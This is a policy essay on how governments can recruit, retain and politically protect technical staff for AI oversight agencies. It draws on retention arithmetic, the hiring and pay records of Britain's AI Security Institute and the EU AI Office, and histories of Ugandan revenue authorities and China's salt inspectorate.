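Even well-chosen specialists leave. Suppose the government has one specialist in each of twelve ministries, each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, and the government replaces none of them. The chance that a given ministry still has its specialist after two years is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

Now suppose that one agency employs all twelve, with three people in each of four skills, such as model testing, cybersecurity, data analysis and technology law. Each person has a 44% chance of leaving within two years. The agency loses a given skill only if all three people with that skill leave, which has a probability of 0.4375 × 0.4375 × 0.4375, or about 8%. It therefore has about a 92% chance of keeping the skill.

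| Years without replacement | A given ministry still has its one expert | The agency still has at least one of three people in a given skill | The agency still has at least two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 | 56% | 92% | 59% |
| 3 | 42% | 81% | 38% |
| 5 | 24% | 56% | 14% |

In this calculation, putting people together doesn't make them more likely to stay, so an average of 6.75 of the twelve remain after two years in either arrangement. The agency is better off because its staff can cover for one another, but the chance that it still has all four skills by then is only about 70%. After five years without hiring, it is no more likely to have a given skill than a ministry was to have its expert after two.

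The calculation assumes that people leave independently, but colleagues often don't. A pay freeze affects all of them at once, and an engineer who joins a company may recruit her two closest workmates. If the three people with a given skill always left together, the agency's 92% would fall to the ministry's 56%.

An agency can also lose all its specialists at once if a new government closes it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this within two years, and that specialists in the ministries would keep their jobs. The chance that a given skill survives in the agency then falls to about 73%. Spreading the specialists across ministries is safer on this measure only if the chance of closure exceeds about 39%, which is high but not absurd for a new agency whose sponsor may lose the next election.

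Replacing staff who leave would raise the figures for both arrangements. It would probably help the agency more, because its remaining engineers can assess applicants and train new hires, while a ministry that has lost its only specialist has nobody who can assess applicants. Departure rates may also differ. If McDonnell is right about isolated specialists, they will leave faster than 25% a year, though a well-known team may attract more offers from companies.

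The numbers don't account for local knowledge. A specialist who works in the health ministry learns which hospitals keep usable records and which official actually approves purchases. An agency can recover part of this knowledge by assigning each specialist two or three ministries to visit regularly.

### What happens to the offices that lose them

Hiring the twelve specialists may leave other government offices short of skilled staff. If a new AI agency hires the statistics office's only data engineer, the government's AI tests may improve while its census gets worse. Hickey's 2023 study includes evidence of effective agencies harming the rest of the state in this way. The finance ministry division that McDonnell studied also took people from neighbouring units, and another part of the ministry paid for its future director's time while the division tested that person for the job.

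How much the state loses when an agency recruits from elsewhere in government depends on what the person was doing before. One young official who moved to the same division told McDonnell that in her old unit she came to work and had nothing to do. That unit can't have lost much when she left. Isolates generally achieve less than their abilities would allow, so the state should lose less by moving them than one would expect from their CVs. Moving someone who keeps the hospital records or the payroll running would do more harm, so an AI agency should look first among private firms, new graduates and nationals abroad.

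A strong unit also depends on other departments. The finance ministry's division could not finish the national budget without their figures, and its junior staff spent whole days going from office to office to collect them, sometimes doing the departments' work themselves. An AI agency that hired every technical person in the government would have the same problem, because nobody in the ministries could give it usable records or act on its findings.

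In *The politics of state capacity in post-genocide Rwanda*, Chemouni argues that the country's strongest agencies, the finance ministry, the revenue authority and the central bank, led a systematic programme of state-building rather than being isolated pockets of effectiveness. The ruling party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, needed rapid development to strengthen its legitimacy, especially among the Hutu majority, and it gave the finance ministry unprecedented power over other ministries. His account is a counterexample to the idea that strong agencies must grow at the expense of other agencies. But Rwanda's leaders wanted the whole state to perform, and a government that wants only one good agency has less reason to share that agency's staff.

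A government that wants to share its specialists can use secondment, in which an official works in another office for a fixed period and keeps the original post. But if the AI agency lent out one of its three specialists in each skill for two years, its chance of still having a given skill at the end without recalling anyone would drop from 92% to 81%. A specialist who goes alone to a weak ministry may also become isolated there. Sending two people for six months to help with a particular purchase or inspection would reduce both risks, and the ministry could assign some of its own staff to work with them.

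## How have AI institutes hired people whom industry also wants?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Union's AI Office both need engineers whom AI companies would pay far more. AISI tests advanced models and researches their risks but cannot punish companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act. Both have more money than most governments could give such a body. AISI has built its technical team faster, using some expensive methods and some that cost almost nothing.

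### How AISI grew

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had formed earlier that year. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It started with a budget of £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article that compares it with the EU office. By August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that housed AISI, reported more than 100 technical staff in its July 2026 annual report. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and set up a department for business, innovation, science and trade, Computer Weekly reported.

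DSIT's spending plans give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to 2029/30. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). AISI also has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers.

### Hiring without an open competition

British civil servants normally win their jobs in open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces the rules. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Commission to make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of these, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. A department can usually make a temporary appointment on its own authority, subject to audit.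 But it needs the Commission's prior approval for anyone paid at or above the minimum for the second band of the Senior Civil Service, the grades that run departments.

AISI relied on temporary appointments from early on. DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that it had appointed 16 people by exception since the start of July 2024, and that many of its recent exceptions were for AISI technical staff on short terms.

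The pay threshold probably slowed hiring. AISI's salaries could put a research engineer over the threshold, even though the engineer didn't run a department, and the Civil Service Commission then had to approve the appointment. AI companies hire much faster, normally taking one week from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

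AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted "Class Approvals", which let the Commission approve a type of post before the department knows who will fill it. The department first has to show a compelling need. The Commission then sets conditions on the kind of role and how AISI recruits for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI can appoint a small number of people who meet those conditions without seeking approval for each one, but it must regularly report their details to the Commission. After AISI improved its reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions it allowed, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

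The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people AISI recruited between April and October 2025, from research engineers to the head of testing. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 people on the list, mostly lawyers and academics, were on secondment from other employers. The Commission leaves out anyone whose name is confidential, so AISI may have hired more people this way.

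Exceptions make people suspicious because a minister could also use them to hire a friend. After several appointments by exception drew public interest, the Commission reviewed those that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied but recommended clearer justifications and several stages of approval. In a follow-up review that began in December 2025, it found that only about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations.

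An unqualified applicant with good connections would find it hard to pass the selection process at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, asks for a CV and a short note. After a screening interview, candidates do a take-home exercise based on the job. They could get help with the exercise, but they then have to defend it in a discussion with someone who already does that job at AISI. They also have a behavioural interview and meet senior leaders.

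The Commission and AISI describe the pilot as a success, but they designed it, and the Commission does not say how long AISI now takes to hire someone. Some obstacles remain. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts who are new to Britain out of classified discussions. He also thinks name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names to prevent bias, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills.

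### What AISI pays

AISI pays its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a technical allowance. The August 2026 advert gives these annual figures:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
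| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

An AI Safety Institute advert that was online by December 2024 already listed a range of £65,000 to £135,000 for levels 3 to 6. Base salaries have risen since then, but AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount. In early 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute advertised for a head of cyber and autonomous systems at £105,000, with a base of £58,040. By August the base at that level was £3,580 higher, but the lowest total was still £105,000. The recruit would gain only about £1,000 a year in employer pension contributions, which are 28.97% of base salary.

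The allowance makes a large difference to pay within the civil service. The AI Security Institute's advert *Delivery Manager- AI & Future of Work Unit* is for a non-technical post in the same department, which also starts at £58,040 in London. With the allowance, the head of cyber earned about 80% more than a newcomer to that post, although both had the same base salary.

Companies still pay far more. According to Transformer, technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure dollar packages. AISI's highest advertised salary is about $196,000 at the exchange rate in Transformer's article, less than a fifth of a million-dollar package. The allowance can't match company pay, but it can make the job affordable for an engineer with a mortgage and children. McDonnell's Ghanaian units had very few people at that stage of life.

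The allowances are also a small part of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff received an average of £50,000 each, the total would be £5 million a year, less than 8% of the £66 million budget for 2025/26.

### The AI Office has powers but is still hiring

The European Commission's AI Office opened in 2024. In spring 2025 it had 100 staff and planned to have 140 by the end of the year (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). That autumn, Transformer found that it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. By mid-2026 the Commission still put the number at "more than 140", with over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Axel Voss, a member of the European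 Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

Senior scientific posts stayed empty for a long time. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had not filled the post by autumn 2025. The safety unit also had no head at that point, although the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August.

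Recent job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, another member of the Parliament, told Transformer that this pay would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

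Nationality also limits who can be hired. Transformer reports that the office's staff must be EU citizens and that the Commission faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The citizenship rule has exceptions. Kroet recalls that in 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist and said EU rules allowed it. She withdrew after a political backlash, which may have made officials reluctant to try again. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

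Since August 2026 the AI Office has had powers that AISI lacks. It can require makers of general-purpose models to hand over information and, where necessary, give it access to a model. It can also order corrective action and fine them. But many of the people meant to use these powers have not started work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement jobs to be filled during 2027. The deadline was 8 September, five weeks after the powers took effect, and the last recruits may not start until more than a year after that.

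The Commission's contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, pass a general EU staff test and speak two official EU languages. The Commission does not have to make an offer after an interview, and it can delay or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short, so an engineer with another offer has little reason to wait.

Not all of these jobs require AI expertise. Besides technology specialists, the Commission wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff who can keep track of correspondence and deadlines. AI companies compete less for paralegals than for engineers, so a regulator can hire part of its staff from the ordinary labour market.

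An oversight agency will need engineers, and probably more of them as the technology changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to fund. In the EU, the AI Office also shares enforcement with national authorities, which need their own experts.

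### Why people came

AISI's hiring advantage over the AI Office has several possible causes, and comparing only two agencies cannot show which ones mattered. AISI started with more than twice as much money, paid more, hired faster and accepted applicants of more nationalities. It is also in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that European AI experts often choose London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. The work also differs, since AISI mainly needs researchers to do research, while the AI Office needs people who will apply a law.

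Uuk describes candidates who applied to the AI Office and then took other jobs, which is fairly direct evidence that hiring speed mattered. If that was common, higher salaries alone would not have solved the problem. It is harder to tell how much pay contributed. AISI pays more than the AI Office, but both pay so far below the top companies that anyone who left one of those companies for either must also have had reasons other than pay.

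AISI attracts researchers partly by offering pre-release versions of leading models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. Few employers outside the AI companies can offer all three. AISI gets the models through agreements that developers could withdraw from, whereas the AI Office can now demand access by law. If the AI Office uses that power often, it may become a more interesting place for engineers to work.

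AISI could also offer well-known colleagues. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that people often asked him about the move because they were considering something similar. When a respected researcher joins, others are more likely to apply, much as good staff attracted one another in McDonnell's account of Ghana.

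Irving's account is also good evidence that purpose matters to recruits. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, he called the job his favourite so far and said he had never worked anywhere so full of people who took AI seriously and wanted to improve the world. He also valued access to senior decision makers, and soon after arriving he helped word the international safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul. He had expected to give up technical research for policy advice but found that he could do both.

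His account shows that a mission can attract some experts at below-market pay. But people who joined AISI can't explain why others turned it down, and the government added tens of thousands of pounds to each salary, so it evidently did not think the mission was enough. The AI Office also has a serious mission, as well as legal powers, and it still struggled to hire. A mission seems to attract people best when they can live comfortably on the salary and get an offer quickly. In the Mexico experiment, higher pay did not reduce applicants' interest in public service, which suggests that agencies can pay more without weakening the mission's appeal.

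AISI's mission also appeals to an unusual group of people who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want to work on that danger. An agency that checks lending software in Lusaka would have to find people who care about fair loans, and those people may have fewer offers from abroad.

### Who has left

Public information about departures from AISI mostly concerns well-known people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing as directors in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving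 left for family reasons. Leung, who had become chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 but stayed as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Neither these names nor the headcounts give a departure rate. A team that grows from 90 to 100 may have lost five people and hired 15, or lost 40 and hired 50. AISI's use of fixed terms suggests that it often has to replace people or renew their contracts. If all 100 technical staff had 24-month contracts with evenly spread start dates, about 50 contracts would end each year, or roughly one a week. A large team with a good reputation can cope with that, but a small one could lose a whole area of expertise within a month.

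Governments also take staff from one another. Transformer found at least two people who moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and one who had gone the other way. Poorer states face the same competition, since AISI can sponsor visas for almost any nationality. A Kenyan or Ghanaian agency that trains an excellent tester may lose that person to AISI.

### What a poorer government could copy

The work test, like the trials at Ghana's finance ministry, is easy to copy. An agency can also let staff publish their results and give them direct access to ministers at almost no cost. It cannot offer pre-release models or a supercomputer, but it may offer local engineers work they can't get elsewhere, such as testing the systems that run the country's hospitals and welfare payments.

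A class approval also costs little, but it depends on an honest regulator. If the president chooses the civil service commissioners and expects favours from them, permission to skip open competition gives patrons quick access to the best-paid jobs in government. Such a country could require an outside examiner, perhaps from a foreign university or another AI institute, to mark the work test and veto anyone who fails. It could also publish every appointee's name, as Britain does for most of its highest-paid exceptions.

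In countries with low public salaries, an allowance like Britain's may still leave pay far below what industry offers. Suppose a ministry pays an engineer $12,000 a year and a foreign company would pay her $60,000 to work from home. An 80% increase, like the one for AISI's head of cyber, would raise her pay to $21,600, or 36% of the company's offer. To reach half of that offer, the ministry would have to add $18,000 a year, or $216,000 for a team of twelve. Many governments could afford that, but doctors and teachers will ask why they don't get the same, and a later minister may cut the allowance. Keeping the allowance separate from base salary, as Britain does, helps because the government can pay it to a few specialists without changing the pay scale for everyone else.

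London's concentration of AI researchers took decades to develop, and no hiring rule can reproduce it. A poorer country could try to recruit its own citizens who live abroad and let some of them work remotely for part of the year, as long as the job doesn't involve secret material.

### When testers come from the companies they test

AISI and the AI Office both hire from AI companies because people who have built advanced models know where to look for faults in them. AISI hired Leung and Irving this way, and the AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google. Such hiring carries a risk that testers will go easy on a former employer or on a company where they hope to work next. Many of AISI's staff have two-year contracts, so they have to think about their next job from the start. Neither Leung nor Irving went straight back to an AI company. Irving founded a non-profit organisation,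 and Leung took a part-time post at Stanford University. There is little public information about where less prominent staff go.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs that officials take after they leave. Since October 2025, the Civil Service Commission has advised on how departments apply the rules and scrutinised the results, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. Under the AI Office's 2026 call, new staff will be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The Civil Service Commission's list of AISI recruits gives their names and job titles but not their previous employers, so outsiders cannot easily check who might have a conflict.

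Strict conflict-of-interest rules can deter recruits. An engineer offered a two-year contract may refuse it if she can't work for an AI company for a year afterwards, unless the government pays her for that year. Excluding staff only from particular cases costs less. An agency could record each employee's former employers, shareholdings and current job applications, and bar anyone with a recent tie to a company from signing that company's test results. In a poorer country, the company will more often be a local bank or phone operator than OpenAI. If the agency has three people who can do the test, it can exclude one and still have a second to run it and a third to check the work.

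## What protects an agency from political interference?

Conflict-of-interest rules help protect a test result from companies, but politicians may want a different result too. Suppose an AI oversight agency finds that a welfare ministry's new fraud-detection system wrongly accuses hundreds of pensioners. The minister could order the agency to drop the finding, cut its budget, replace its director or fill its vacancies with supporters. Insulation is whatever makes those moves difficult. It comes in four main kinds:

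- Formal autonomy is independence written into law, such as a separate board, budget or pay scale. It blocks routine orders from a ministry and can free the agency from civil service rules that slow hiring or hold down pay.
- A political sponsor is a ruler or senior politician who protects an agency because its results serve him or her. A sponsor can block attacks from other powerful people, including those who would ignore a law.
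- Secure money is income that politicians cannot easily withhold, such as a fixed share of a fee. It blocks punishment through the budget, which a minister can always explain as thrift.
- Control over hiring and dismissal means that the agency's own managers choose its staff and decide who leaves. It blocks patronage appointments and protects an employee who writes an unwelcome report.

An agency with one kind of protection can still be exposed. A sponsor can't protect it from the sponsor's own interference, and a minister who can't dismiss an engineer may still be able to cut the funding for her tests. Tax collection offers the best evidence on how the four protections work together, because many African governments gave their tax offices formal autonomy from the 1990s onwards and researchers can measure the revenue collected.

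### How the Uganda Revenue Authority lost its protection

Between 1986 and 1991, Uganda's taxes averaged only 5.8% of national income. In September 1991 the government moved tax collection out of the finance ministry and into a semi-autonomous revenue authority, a public body with its own management and pay. *The politics of taxation in Uganda* (Hickey, 2023) follows the authority over three decades, drawing on about fifty interviews. The finance minister apparently got the idea from his Ghanaian counterpart at a Commonwealth meeting, and a Ghanaian team helped set it up.

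The Uganda Revenue Authority Act (1991) provides for a board, a commissioner general, audits and annual reports. Part of the board's job is to shield the authority from politicians, but the finance minister appoints its members and, on the board's recommendation, the commissioner general. The finance ministry also funds the authority's operations. The authority's independence therefore depended on politicians' goodwill from the beginning.

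At first the Uganda Revenue Authority had plenty of goodwill. Experienced foreigners took the senior posts and trained Ugandans to replace them. *Revenue Authorities and State Capacity in Anglophone Africa* (Fjeldstad and Moore, 2008) reports that average pay in 1991 was eight to nine times that of matching civil service posts. The authority put all 1,700 staff on probation and dismissed about 250 of them. Taxes rose from 6.8% of national income in 1991/92 to 11.3% in 1996/97. When traders went on strike against a new value added tax in 1996, President Yoweri Museveni defended the tax in public, although he had taken a long time to accept it. The government was also restricting tax exemptions in this period, so the authority's autonomy can't explain the whole increase.

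In 1997 Elly Rwakakooko became commissioner general, apparently because of his political connections, and served three years. His successor, Annebrit Aslund, was a foreign expert who kept to the rules but had no political backing, and she also served only three years. A former employee said the government didn't renew her contract because large taxpayers had complained to Museveni that she was killing their businesses.

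Museveni also intervened in tax policy, and even independent tax collectors can't collect a tax that a politician has waived. A senior adviser told Hickey that the cabinet approved a 2001 budget without new exemptions and the finance minister read it to parliament. Museveni, who was facing a serious election challenge, then telephoned the minister and demanded exemptions, including some for hotel owners who were his friends.

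Meanwhile the authority's pay advantage shrank, and skilled staff left. Its wages did not change between 1991 and 1998, while prices rose. Fjeldstad and Moore put the advantage in 2000 at four to five times civil service pay, but research that Hickey quotes describes salaries as almost equal by then. The authority met its revenue target only twice between 1996/97 and 2003/04, and taxes in 2003/04 were 11.3% of national income, no higher than in 1996/97.

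Fjeldstad (2005), in *Corruption in Tax Administration*, found that patronage also reached the authority from below, through networks of relatives and people from the same community, which formal rules did not break up. An official whose extended family expects help has a reason to bend the rules even without pressure from a minister.

Robinson's *The political economy of governance reforms in Uganda* (2006) traces both the early success of the reforms and their later decline to the president's decision to back a small group of experts and keep other interests away from them. Few people outside that group had a stake in the reforms, so there was little to stop him when he needed patronage to stay in power.

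The authority recovered partly under Allen Kagina, who became commissioner general in 2004 and was close to Museveni. She dismissed the whole staff and rehired selectively, cutting it from 2,100 to 1,500 and removing people whose connections had made them "untouchable". When the finance ministry refused a pay rise, she got one by appealing to the president's office. By the authority's own figures, revenue grew by 317% between 2004 and 2012. But prices rose and the economy grew too, and taxes stayed at about 13% of national income for most of the decade. Hickey attributes much of this stagnation to the tax exemptions the government kept granting. Kagina's closeness to the president also allowed some of his wealthy supporters to negotiate lower taxes.

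### Why legal status alone did little

*Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2018) tests the average effect of such authorities, using data from 46 countries between 1980 and 2015. Twenty-one of those countries set up an authority that was legally separate from the finance ministry and collected both taxes and customs duties.

A simple comparison of revenue before and after would mislead, because governments tended to create these authorities after a fall in revenue. Suppose a country normally collects 15% of national income in tax, drops to 13% in a crisis, opens a revenue authority and returns to 15%. The authority appears to have added two percentage points, although revenue might have recovered anyway. Dom therefore included the previous year's revenue in the main equation:

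log revenue this year = β × (authority operating) + γ × log revenue last year + country effect + year effect + error

β measures the authority's effect, and γ measures how much of one year's revenue level carries over to the next. The country effect covers lasting differences between countries, and the year effect covers events that affect all of them, such as a world recession.

The authorities seem to raise tax revenue by about 9% when the equation leaves out last year's revenue, but including it cuts the estimate to 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 1.1% is only the first year's effect. Since γ is 0.78, the gain would build up over time to about 1.1% ÷ (1 − 0.78), or 5%, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 25%, which is too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Dom's other main method, which lets the effect differ between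 countries, implies an eventual gain of about 1%, with a range from roughly −3% to +6%. On that estimate, a typical authority's effect was much smaller than the effect Uganda's seemed to have in its first five years.

Something else might have been driving both revenue and reform, so Dom also used foreign aid to test the effect. Britain promoted these authorities while France generally preferred centralised administration, so countries that got more of their aid from Britain were more likely to have one. Dom again found no clear effect on revenue. The authorities also did not lastingly improve tax collection relative to what each economy could bear, make revenue steadier or reduce corruption.

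These are average effects, so good authorities may have cancelled out bad ones. Dom had no data on how independent each authority was in practice and could test only whether it had the legal form. Fjeldstad and Moore help explain why the form might matter so little. A truly independent authority, they suggest, would have its own legal status, a board that the government doesn't control, a chief executive who answers only to that board, and funding that doesn't depend on the annual government budget. They compare this model with a 2006 International Monetary Fund survey, in which seven of eleven authorities in English-speaking Africa relied entirely on the annual budget. The president or finance minister almost always appointed the board. Mauritius was the only country where the board alone chose the chief executive.

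Most of these authorities were therefore formally autonomous but lacked secure funding, and their leaders owed their jobs to politicians. In Zambia under President Frederick Chiluba, the government told the revenue authority not to tax certain businesses, including some owned by ruling-party politicians, while opposition politicians faced frequent audits.

Fjeldstad and Moore do not regard the authorities as a failure. They think the reform made it easier to introduce taxpayer numbers, offices for large firms and computer systems. They attribute the relative success of Rwanda's and South Africa's authorities to good pay, strong internal controls and clear political support. In their view, lasting autonomy "cannot be granted, but has to be continually earned", because an agency must keep showing its value to the people who could end it.

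### China's salt tax service

The Sino-Foreign Salt Inspectorate kept earning its autonomy, though it began in humiliating circumstances. In 1913 the new Republic of China borrowed £25 million from a group of Western banks, which wanted the salt tax as security, and the government agreed to let the new Inspectorate collect it. Its first head was Sir Richard Dane, who had run salt taxation in British India. A foreign and a Chinese official shared each of the forty or so top posts with equal authority, and both signed the accounts.

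*From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China* (Strauss, 2023) attributes the service's success to its separation from the rest of the government, its firm rules and its results. After the first round of recruitment, almost all Chinese staff entered at the bottom through the service's own open examination, so politicians could not place friends partway up the ranks. Managers dismissed anyone guilty of corruption and moved middle-ranking and senior officials to another district every three or four years, before they could become too friendly with local salt merchants. The service deducted its running costs from the tax before passing on the rest, which helped it pay far more than other government offices.

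These rules protected the staff from relatives and local patrons, but not from military force. In 1927 the Nationalists, who were reuniting the country and saw the service as a relic of imperialism, closed its offices as they advanced. Once in power, their finance officials realised how much money they were losing. People buy salt in good years and bad, so the tax was steadier than customs duties. In 1928 the government revived the service under the finance ministry, with its separate examination and salaries intact. The national personnel ministry resented these privileges, but successive finance ministers protected them because salt had become the government's second-largest source of revenue. The service lasted until the Nationalist government fell in 1949.

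Hiring rules and political sponsorship played different roles in the service's history. The hiring examination helped the service produce results, and those results gave rulers a reason not to interfere with it. Uganda's president also needed revenue, but from the late 1990s he could gain more politically by excusing people from tax.

In 1932 the finance ministry copied the salt service to collect a new tax on factory goods, which worked because there were few enough factories for officials to visit. The same approach failed for income tax because there were far too many taxpayers for the trained staff to check. An AI agency that reviews forty government purchases a year would similarly have a manageable number of cases, but one that tries to supervise every business using a chatbot would have too many for its staff to check.

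### Does support have to come from the top?

Researchers use the word "technopols" for leaders who combine technical skill with political connections, as the heads of Hickey's best agencies did. The Uganda Revenue Authority shows the pattern:

| Years in office | Political backing | Technical skill | Hickey's rating of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1997 | Strong | Strong | Very good |
| 1997–2000 | Strong | Weak | Weak |
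| 2001–2004 | Little | Strong | Weak |
| 2004–2015 | Strong | Strong | Good until 2012, then average |
| From 2015 | Little | Strong | Average up to 2018 |

The combination of technical skill and political connections matters because protecting an agency involves constant bargaining. Technical skill helps a leader see which political requests would do serious damage and suggest less harmful alternatives. Connections allow the leader to refuse, or to reach the president before an opponent does. Kagina also met regularly with major taxpayers and members of parliament to explain what she was doing, so complaints were less likely to surprise her.

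Five people in one country are too few to settle whether technopols protect an agency from interference, and hindsight may have affected how the interviewees described them. A technopol may also be partly a sign of political support that already existed, because a president who badly wants revenue will look for someone able and then back that person.

Hickey and McDonnell disagree about how much agencies need such support. McDonnell thinks a cluster of capable people can become a strong unit even if no president set out to build it. Hickey traces good agencies to a country's politics. On the blog of the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, his team describes these agencies as part of how all states develop, as rulers build capacity while trying to survive threats to their power.

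McDonnell and Hickey disagree partly because they chose different agencies. Most of McDonnell's Ghanaian units are small, and several do technical work that few politicians follow closely, but one, the Commercial Courts, had the chief justice's support. Hickey's finance ministries and revenue authorities make decisions that cost presidents' friends money, so politicians could hardly overlook them.

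The salt service maintained its standards through the mid-1920s, when the central government controlled little outside Beijing and could not have offered much support. Yet it would have disappeared in 1927 if the new rulers had not wanted its revenue. Support from the top seems less important for becoming competent than for surviving a decision that angers someone powerful. An AI agency could therefore spend a year or two quietly testing hospital chatbots without a president's help, but it would need a strong ally by the time it failed a system that a minister had already announced.

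### Who controls a protected agency?

Insulating an agency from politics can also weaken democratic control over it. The Malawian economist Thandika Mkandawire wrote of "choiceless democracies", in which people could vote out a government but not its economic policies, because foreign lenders and protected officials had already settled them. Shielding a central bank or finance ministry from patronage may also shield it from voters who have good reasons to want different policies. The same objection could apply to insulating an agency that decides which AI systems hospitals and schools may use.

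Mohan (2019) argues in *Pockets of effectiveness* that an institution can work well while serving only a narrow elite, and gives the example of colonial rule through African chiefs, which was fairly effective at controlling rural people. Similarly, Strauss writes that nobody reading the salt service's records would guess how much some peasants hated the salt tax. In 1933, 15,000 people marched against it in one county and 20,000 protested in another, many of them poor farmers who sold home-made salt to get by.

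Fjeldstad and Moore observe that African revenue authorities described as autonomous sometimes answered to one person, usually the president. They recommend sharing control among several institutions. For an AI agency, parliament, the judiciary and a medical association could each nominate board members for long fixed terms. The government would have to let these bodies make their own choices. Nearly every revenue authority's board in English-speaking Africa had a member from the private sector, but the government always picked that person.

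A fixed mandate can limit what protected experts decide. In the welfare example, the agency can measure how many pensioners the system wrongly accuses, but its engineers have no special authority to say how many are acceptable. Parliament could set the limit in advance, or the minister could accept the error rate and defend that decision publicly. Either way, elected politicians are responsible for the choice, and the agency's independence covers only the measurement.

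When an agency publishes its findings, voters, journalists and outside experts can check its work, and a minister has a harder time hiding a bad result. The agency may have to withhold some details, such as instructions for breaking into a system. To stop ministers from using that exception too broadly, the law could set a deadline for publication and require anyone who blocks publication to give written reasons to a parliamentary committee.

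Audits and reports to parliament help guard against different abuses. An auditor can check whether the agency hired the best candidate and spent its money properly, while a parliamentary committee can ask why it tested one company and ignored another. But the two together do not always prevent interference. The law provides for both at Uganda's revenue authority, and politicians still interfered with it. Reports can also come too late. Under a 2015 law, Uganda's finance minister can grant a company a tax exemption and justify it to parliament after the company has the money. Similarly, a report on an AI system could reach parliament after the ministry has signed a ten-year contract.

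These safeguards don't remove Mkandawire's objection, since a parliament controlled by the ruling party may never read the reports. But they weaken the objection more for a body that tests and publishes than for one that can ban a product. An AI regulator that can fine or prohibit would also need courts that can overturn its decisions.

### Why would a ruler protect an AI agency?

Rulers protected the salt service because it brought in money, but an AI oversight agency brings in none, and it may criticise a ministry's favourite system or delay a large investor. The American AI institute lost its independence, and agencies in Ghana and Kenya declined after elections. These cases suggest that an agency needs someone with power who wants its results, because general approval of its purpose will not protect it for long.

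The most likely sponsor is a finance minister, who has to pay for other ministries' mistakes. A $50,000 test of a proposed $5 million purchase pays for itself if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a complete waste of the money. The agency would need to record what it saved, because people soon forget a contract that was never signed. It would also make enemies of the ministries whose purchases it stopped, so it should not depend on one of them for its budget.

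A president may care about avoiding a scandal, because voters will blame the government rather than the supplier if a software error costs thousands of pensioners their benefits. The agency could send its findings to the ministry thirty days before publishing them, which would give the minister time to fix the fault and announce the repair. The deadline has to be firm, or ministers will use the thirty days to negotiate over the wording.

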